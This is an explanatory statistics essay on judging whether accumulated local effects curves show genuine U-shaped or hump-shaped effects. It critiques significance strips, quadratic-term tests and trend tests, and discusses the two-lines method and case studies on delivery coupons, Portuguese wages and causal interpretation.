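In *ALE-based statistics for statistical inference and effect sizes*, Okoli (2025) also uses a second band, a horizontal grey strip around the median outcome that shows how large an effect could appear by chance. To make it, Okoli adds a column of random numbers to the data, retrains the model, and records the highest and lowest points of the random column's ALE curve. After about 1,000 repetitions, Okoli sets the limits of the strip so that 95% of the random features' curves lie entirely inside it. Okoli counts an effect as statistically significant only where the bootstrap interval around the curve does not overlap the strip.

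The confidence regions present this comparison as a table, dividing the feature's range into stretches where the interval is below the strip, overlaps it or is above it.

Okoli summarizes each curve with two effect sizes in the units of the outcome. The ALE range (ALER) is its lowest and highest centred value. The ALE deviation (ALED) is the average distance from zero over the data:

ALED = Σ n_k |ALE_k| / Σ n_k

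In the eight-row example, using the heights at the upper edges, the ALED is (0.375 + 1.625 + 0.875 + 2.125)/4 = 1.25 and the ALER runs from −1.625 to 2.125. The correlation is zero, so the ALED detects an effect that the correlation misses. But like the general measures of dependence, it does not distinguish a U from a hump or a straight line. The normalized versions, NALED and NALER, convert the heights to percentiles of the outcome so that analysts can compare datasets.

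For the schools' mean socioeconomic status, the ALED was 1.06 points, with a bootstrap interval of 0.61 to 1.45, and the ALER was −6.8 to 2.6. The median score was 12.9. The NALED was 12.7, so the average effect was equivalent to about 13 percentile points of the schools' scores. The curve was below the strip for the ten schools with the lowest status and above it for a few near the top. For the 127 schools in between, 79% of the total, the interval overlapped the strip.

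The curve also turns down at the end, from 15.4 to 14.6. The last interval contains only one school, and the bootstrap limits there are 12.1 and 16.3, so the downturn is not good evidence of a hump.

Okoli writes that such regions show where a feature "may be active or inactive". This is a mistake because the comparison uses the curve's height, while the slope shows the effect. Even a steep straight line has to cross the strip somewhere, and the table would label that part "overlap". The socioeconomic curve rises by 3 points across the stretch of 127 schools. At a status of −0.59, the interval is 10.3 to 12.2, and at 0.57 it is 13.3 to 15.2. Both intervals overlap the strip, but they are about a point apart.

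The overlap rule is also stricter than a test at the 5% level. When two independent estimates have the same standard error, requiring their 95% intervals not to overlap amounts to a test at about the 0.6% level. That caution may be welcome in a dataset of 160 schools, but it makes overlap even weaker evidence that a feature has no effect.

The strip can be too narrow in other cases, because the random columns are independent of all the real features. In a linear model, an irrelevant feature's coefficient varies 2.3 times as much when the feature has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature as when it is independent. Flexible models probably have a similar problem. Random columns with realistic correlations would give a fairer comparison, but they are harder to construct.

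In Okoli's own example, the effect sizes for a random feature were statistically significant. It had an ALED of 0.36 and an ALER of −1.4 to 1.5, and the reported p-values for all three numbers were 0.000. The confidence regions gave the correct result for the same feature, with overlap over its whole range. Okoli chose the random seed to make the example interesting, but that alone is unlikely to explain such small p-values.

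A more likely cause is that the reported effect sizes are averages over models trained on resamples, while the reference values come from models trained on the full dataset. Resamples contain duplicate rows, which make chance patterns look better supported, and ALED averages absolute values, so extra noise always raises it. Applying the same bootstrap to the random columns would make the comparison fair, but would require perhaps 100,000 model fits instead of 1,100.

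## What evidence is enough to call an effect U-shaped?

Calling an effect U-shaped requires evidence both that it falls and that it later rises. A dip in the ALE curve isn't enough, because noise alone usually produces one. If a feature has no effect on average, and the local effects in 20 bins are independent and equally noisy, the curve's lowest point will lie between its two ends 75% of the time.

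### Reading the curve, the data and the band together

The steps below are for a U. For a hump, look for the highest point instead and swap the falls and rises.

1. Choose the range before looking at the curve, for example from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the feature. This keeps a few rows in a sparse tail from supplying half of the U.
2. Find the lowest bin edge in that range, which locates the turning point of a single dip to within one bin on either side.
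3. Add up the local effects to the left of the lowest edge to get the total fall, and those to the right of it to get the total rise.
4. Calculate an interval for each total, preferably by refitting the model on resampled data. Keep the bin edges and the turning point the same in every refit.
5. Count the rows on both sides of the turning point, and check a rug or histogram for gaps near it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other values of K and with another type of model.

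It is reasonable to call the model's average effect U-shaped if both intervals exclude zero, both sides have plenty of rows, and the dip persists across the repetitions. If only the rise is clear, the effect may be flat before it.

The two totals can also miss extra turns. A W-shaped effect, like a U-shaped one, has a fall before its lowest point and a rise after it, so one still has to look at the whole curve.

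### The eight rows again

In the eight-row example with K = 4, the curve is lowest at the edge −0.5, with four rows on each side. The local effects before that edge add up to a fall of 3.75, with a standard error of 1.12, and those after it add up to a rise of 3.75, with a standard error of 1.80. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives intervals of 1.6 to 5.9 for the fall and 0.2 to 7.3 for the rise. Both intervals exclude zero, though the second only narrowly.

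But 1.96 is far too small a multiplier here, because each standard error comes from bins with two rows. The correct multiplier is at least 4.3, which widens the intervals to at least ±4.8 and ±7.8, so both include zero. Eight rows are too few to establish either half of the U, and we know the U is real only because we have the formula for f.

Changing K gives these results:

| K | Lowest edge | Total fall (standard error) | Total rise (standard error) |
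|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 3.75 (0.87) | 3.75 (1.44) |
| 4 | −0.5 | 3.75 (1.12) | 3.75 (1.80) |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.75 (unknown) | 4.25 (unknown) |

With K = 8, most bins have a single row, so we can't estimate a standard error. The curve dips in all three cases, but the bin edge where it is lowest moves from one side of the gap in the data to the other, so we can't locate the turning point more precisely than that.

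### The search for the lowest point

We split the curve at −0.5 because that is the edge, of the five, where the curve is lowest, but these intervals also treat the point as fixed in advance. Splitting there gives the largest fall and the largest rise of any possible split, so both totals tend to be too large and their intervals are too narrow.

Consider an effect that falls steeply and then stays flat, so that there is no rise to find. If the analyst fixes the turning point in advance, a 95% interval for the rise will lie entirely above zero 2.5% of the time. If the analyst uses the lowest edge instead, and the errors are independent, normal and of equal size, this happens 3.7% of the time when the flat part has two bins. With more bins the rate climbs towards 15%. For a large number of bins,

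Pr{rise > c standard errors} = exp(−c²/2)

so the multiplier would have to be about 2.7, instead of 1.96, to bring the rate back to 2.5%.

Regressions with a breakpoint have the same problem. *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models* (2014) warns that the common method of trying every possible breakpoint and keeping the one that fits best increases the risk of finding a non-linearity where none exists.

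The cleanest solution is to split the data in half, using one half to train a model and choose the turning point, and the other to train a second model and measure the fall before that point and the rise after it. This needs a large dataset. In a small one, the turning point could come from an earlier study.

If every refit uses its own lowest point, the curve's fall to that point and its rise afterward can never be negative, so refitting doesn't solve the problem. One can instead fix the turning point and calculate the share of refits in which the curve is lower there than at both ends. *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (2009) recommends a similar confidence level for regressions, because two separate p-values make it hard to judge how well the data support a U. For an ALE curve, this share still overstates the support for a U if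 the turning point was chosen from the same data.

### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

Formal tests for U shapes come mostly from economics and psychology, where researchers usually fit

y = α + βx + γx²

to the raw data. If γ is significant and the turning point is within the range of the data, they conclude that the relationship is U-shaped or hump-shaped. But γ only measures curvature, and a curve can bend without ever changing direction.

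The logarithm is a good example because it always rises. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quadratic that fits log(x) best is

−3.33 + 8x − 5x²

This curve peaks at x = 0.8 and then falls. A larger sample only makes the false peak more significant.

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test, which examines the slope at both ends of the range. If x_l and x_h are the lowest and highest values of x, a U requires

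β + 2γx_l < 0 and β + 2γx_h > 0

The test finds a U at the 5% level only if both slopes are significant in one-sided tests at the 5% level. The paper's formula for the rejection region requires both, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly suggests that either is enough. Doing two tests requires no correction, because if the relationship is not a U, at least one slope is zero or has the wrong sign, and that slope passes its test at most 5% of the time.

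An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the turning point and check whether it lies inside the range of the data. The turning point is a ratio of two estimates, −β/(2γ), so Lind and Mehlum use Fieller's method, which gives exact intervals for such ratios when the errors are normal.

They illustrate the test with the Kuznets curve, the theory that inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer. The data are 232 observations from 29 countries, with inequality measured by the Gini coefficient and x the logarithm of GDP per person. Both coefficients look convincing, with t-values of 2.77 and 2.89. But the slope at the rich end is −4.33 with a standard error of 2.34, which gives a t-value of 1.85 and a one-sided p-value of 0.033. The estimated turning point is 8.60, and its 90% interval, 7.44 to 9.58, ends just short of the richest observations, at about 9.7.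 The hump passes the test, but the evidence for the decline is much weaker than the coefficients suggest.

Lind and Mehlum also read seven articles published in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that used regressions to identify a U or a hump. As far as they could tell, none had tested the slopes at both ends.

### Two lines instead of a parabola

Testing the slope at both ends still depends on the assumption that the relationship is quadratic. A quadratic fitted to log(x) has a slope of −2 at x = 1, so with enough data the test will indicate a hump even though log(x) always rises. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, reports that quadratic regressions can have a false-positive rate of 100% under realistic conditions, even with Lind and Mehlum's test. They can also miss a real U in a sample of any size.

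Simonsohn's alternative is to fit one regression line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The relationship counts as U-shaped if the two slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. Each line estimates the average slope in its region, even if the relationship is curved there. For log(x), both slopes are positive wherever one splits the data, so the test does not find a hump.

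The lines don't have to meet at the breakpoint, because forcing them to would make each slope depend on data from the other side, and the false-positive rate could be very high. To choose the breakpoint, Simonsohn developed a "Robin Hood" procedure that strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In his simulations, it detected more true U shapes than the other ways of splitting the data, including his earlier suggestion of splitting at the quadratic's turning point. A reader, Yair Heller, then found a case where the noise was greater on one side than on the other and the false-positive rate was about 20%. Robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise everywhere, fixed this problem.

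One reanalysis shows why the density and the band belong on the plot. A psychology article had reported that people are most creative with moderate use of AI. The 188 workers in the study rated their own AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The quadratic term was significant. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data and added a confidence band to the published curve. The band was so wide that creativity could have risen with AI use over the whole range. The two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81 for the hump.

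The hump came from the way the data were distributed. About 38% of the workers had scores from 1 up to 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% had scores of 6 or more. To fit both the steep part and the flatter part after it, the parabola had to turn down at the end. When Simonsohn removed the workers with scores below 2, the hump disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

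An ALE curve is less prone to this error because each local effect uses only the rows in its own bin. But the error could still come from the fitted model, since the ALE curve of a quadratic regression is the same misleading parabola.

### From raw data to a model's curve

Both tests assume that the rows are independent and that the outcomes contain noise. A fitted model's predictions have no such noise, so the p-values are meaningless if we run the tests on predictions instead of outcomes. The tests would treat the effects of the other features as noise, and we could make any bend significant by computing predictions for more rows. Regressing the predictions on one feature also mixes in the effects of correlated features, as a marginal plot does.

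The logic of the tests still applies. The total fall divided by the distance it covers is an average slope, comparable to the slope of Simonsohn's first line. The total rise divided by its distance is comparable to the slope of the second. As in both tests, each slope has to pass separately. Unlike in those tests, the standard errors should come from refitting the model.

Simonsohn advises against testing for a U with flexible curves, because whether a U appears may depend on an arbitrary choice of smoothing. ALE curves have the same weakness, since they depend on K and on the type of model, so step 6 is necessary.

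An analyst could also check the raw outcomes by choosing the turning point from the ALE curve on the training data, then fitting a line on each side of it to the outcomes of held-out rows, with the other features as covariates. Because the held-out rows weren't used to choose the turning point, the search for it doesn't bias the p-values. However, the covariates enter this regression linearly, so its results may differ from the model's for reasons unrelated to the U.

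### Trend tests on a single curve

*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* summarizes a framework that Messner proposed in 2023 for testing hypotheses with machine learning. The framework first classifies each effect by size, from trivial to large. It then uses the Mann-Kendall test to check whether the effect is monotonic. If it is, the Theil-Sen slope, which is the median slope between pairs of points, shows whether the effect rises or falls.

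The Mann-Kendall test compares every pair of points in a sequence. For heights g₁, ..., g_m from left to right, its statistic is

S = Σ sign(g_l − g_k)

where the sum runs over all pairs with k < l. Dividing S by the number of pairs gives Kendall's τ between position and height, at least when no heights are equal.

Like τ, the test can miss a U. In the eight-row example, the curve rises between four pairs of edges, falls between five and is level between one, so S = −1 and the test detects no trend. It would also detect no trend in a flat curve, so an insignificant result does not show that an effect is non-monotonic.

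A significant result is not reliable if the points come from a single fitted curve, because the test assumes independent points. For a curve that rises at every point, the test statistic is 2.2 standard deviations with five grid points and 14.7 with 100, even if both sets of points come from the same model. The analyst can therefore get almost any level of significance by changing the number of grid points.

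Neighbouring heights on an ALE curve also share most of their errors. If 100 local effects are pure noise, Kendall's τ for their running sum has a standard deviation of about 0.5, but the test assumes 0.07. The test would therefore find a significant trend in most datasets with none. The independent units are datasets, so a valid test has to compare curves from different samples.

### Coupons and the number of restaurants

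*Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare a linear summary with an ALE curve. In summer 2022, the food-delivery platform Ele.me distributed discount coupons in Beijing on behalf of the city, first come, first served. Chen and colleagues matched 3,787 people who got coupons with similar people who tried to get them and failed. On average, the coupons raised a recipient's own spending by 1.80 yuan a day.

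They then used a causal forest, a version of the random forest that estimates how the effect of a treatment varies from person to person. The predictions in this case are effects of coupons on spending, and the features include each person's wealth, past orders and number of restaurants within three kilometres. The number of restaurants has a different relationship with the coupon effect in each of three summaries:

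| Summary | As the number of restaurants increases, the coupon effect |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood averages, without adjustment | rises |
| Linear projection, adjusted for the other features | falls by 0.74 yuan per standard deviation |
| ALE curve | rises up to the 25th percentile, then falls |

Wealthier people respond more to coupons and tend to live near more restaurants, which may explain why the unadjusted relationship is positive. The linear projection removes this influence but gives only one slope. That slope is negative because the ALE curve falls over three quarters of the consumers, so it doesn't show the rise among the first quarter.

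The curve uses 25 bins with equal numbers of people, and the rising part covers about six of them. That is a reasonable amount of data, unlike the handful of heavy AI users in the creativity study. The horizontal axis shows percentiles instead of restaurant counts, which spreads people evenly along it and leaves no sparse tail, but it doesn't show how many restaurants separate one bin from the next.

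The figure has dots for the calculated values and a smoothed line through them, but its caption mentions no uncertainty band. Without one, readers can't tell whether the rise in the first quarter is larger than the noise. The linear coefficient's standard error of 0.065 can't be used instead, because it measures the uncertainty of the slope over the whole range.

That standard error also looks too small. The same regression puts the average coupon effect at 1.96 with a standard error of 0.061, while the main analysis gives 1.80 with a standard error of 0.636. Individual changes in spending have a standard deviation of about 15 yuan, so even a simple comparison of two independent groups of 3,787 people would have a standard error of about 0.36. The control group contains only 1,389 different people, some matched several times, which increases the uncertainty. If the standard error of the −0.74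 coefficient is too small by a similar factor, even the overall decline is in doubt. The hump is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

### Wages, tenure and age

The wage study *TWICE* has far more data, with about 3.4 million yearly records of 750,000 Portuguese workers from 2012 to 2019. Its boosted trees explained 49.3% of the variance in log wages at firms left out of training, compared with 41.5% for the best linear regression. The study compares the two models only on accuracy and does not show a linear coefficient or correlation alongside its ALE curves.

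The ALE curve for tenure, a worker's time at the firm, dips in the first few months and then rises, most clearly after about a year. The curve for age rises steeply through the late 20s and the 30s, flattens in the 40s and then levels off.

The age curve therefore rises steeply and then levels off, rather than forming a hump. A quadratic regression fitted to this shape may still turn down at the end, as it does for log(x), and make older workers' wages appear to decline.

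The dip in tenure is harder to judge. The partial dependence plots also show it for generic workers, specialized workers and managers, so it is probably not caused by how ALE averages over different groups. But those plots describe the same model, so they are not independent evidence. The dip is also at the edge of the data, since the sample excludes workers with less than two months of tenure, and the fall covers only a few months. The captions describe neither an uncertainty band nor the density of the data.

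With millions of rows, the sampling error is probably small, but it is larger than it would be if the rows were independent, because the same workers appear in several years and colleagues share an employer. To get a realistic interval for the fall, one would have to resample whole firms and refit the model each time.

### When does a bend in the model say something about the world?

Even a U that passes every check so far may exist only in the model. *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction* (Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak, 2025) argues, as Zhu and Apley do, that a curve that contradicts expert knowledge points to a fault in the model or its training data, such as a spurious correlation, and not in ALE. But ALE can also be at fault, because wide or empty bins can distort the curve.

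A bend describes the data only if the model predicts well on both sides of the turning point. Overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since a wage model could explain half the variance among all workers and still be wrong about those in their first year. One can check both sides by averaging the prediction errors for held-out rows in each bin.

Another useful comparison is with a model that can't produce a U. Many boosted-tree programs let the user force the predictions to be monotonic in a chosen feature. If the constrained model predicts new cases just as well, the outcomes don't support the U.

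Accurate predictions are not enough to show that an effect is causal. *TWICE* calls a causal explanation of the early dip in wages unlikely and attributes the dip mostly to the mix of people who have just been hired. Many new workers in Portugal start on temporary or subsidized trainee contracts with low pay, and the type of contract is not one of the model's features. The model may predict these wages correctly, but that doesn't mean that a given worker's pay falls during the first months.

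Chen and colleagues state that the slope of their curves shows how a feature changes the effect of coupons only if no unobserved influence on that effect is correlated with the feature. This assumption is much harder to defend for the number of nearby restaurants than for the coupons themselves. Whether someone got a coupon depended partly on how quickly the daily quota ran out, but people choose where they live. Those who live near many restaurants may differ from others in how often they cook or how late they work, and the data include neither.

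Adding a missing variable can change which effect the curve measures. Zhu and Apley illustrate omitted variables with the history of scurvy. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption would suggest that citrus prevents the disease, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling destroys the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. If researchers had measured vitamin C and included it in the model, they would probably have understood the cause better.

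In an ideal model that includes both citrus and vitamin C intake, the ALE curve for citrus would be flat, because two sailors with the same vitamin C intake have the same risk of scurvy however much citrus they eat. Citrus has no direct effect, meaning one that does not pass through the other features in the model, but it has a large total effect because fresh citrus supplies vitamin C. Leaving citrus off a ship because its curve is flat would therefore be a serious mistake. Zhu and Apley say that their methods describe direct effects on the fitted model, and they suggest using those effects to plan follow-up studies of what influences the important features.

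A U-shaped effect can disappear when a model also includes the features through which it acts. If a model of household energy use includes hours of heating and air conditioning, its ALE curve for outdoor temperature may be almost flat, while the curve from a model without those hours is U-shaped. Predicting how a cold week will change energy use requires the second model.
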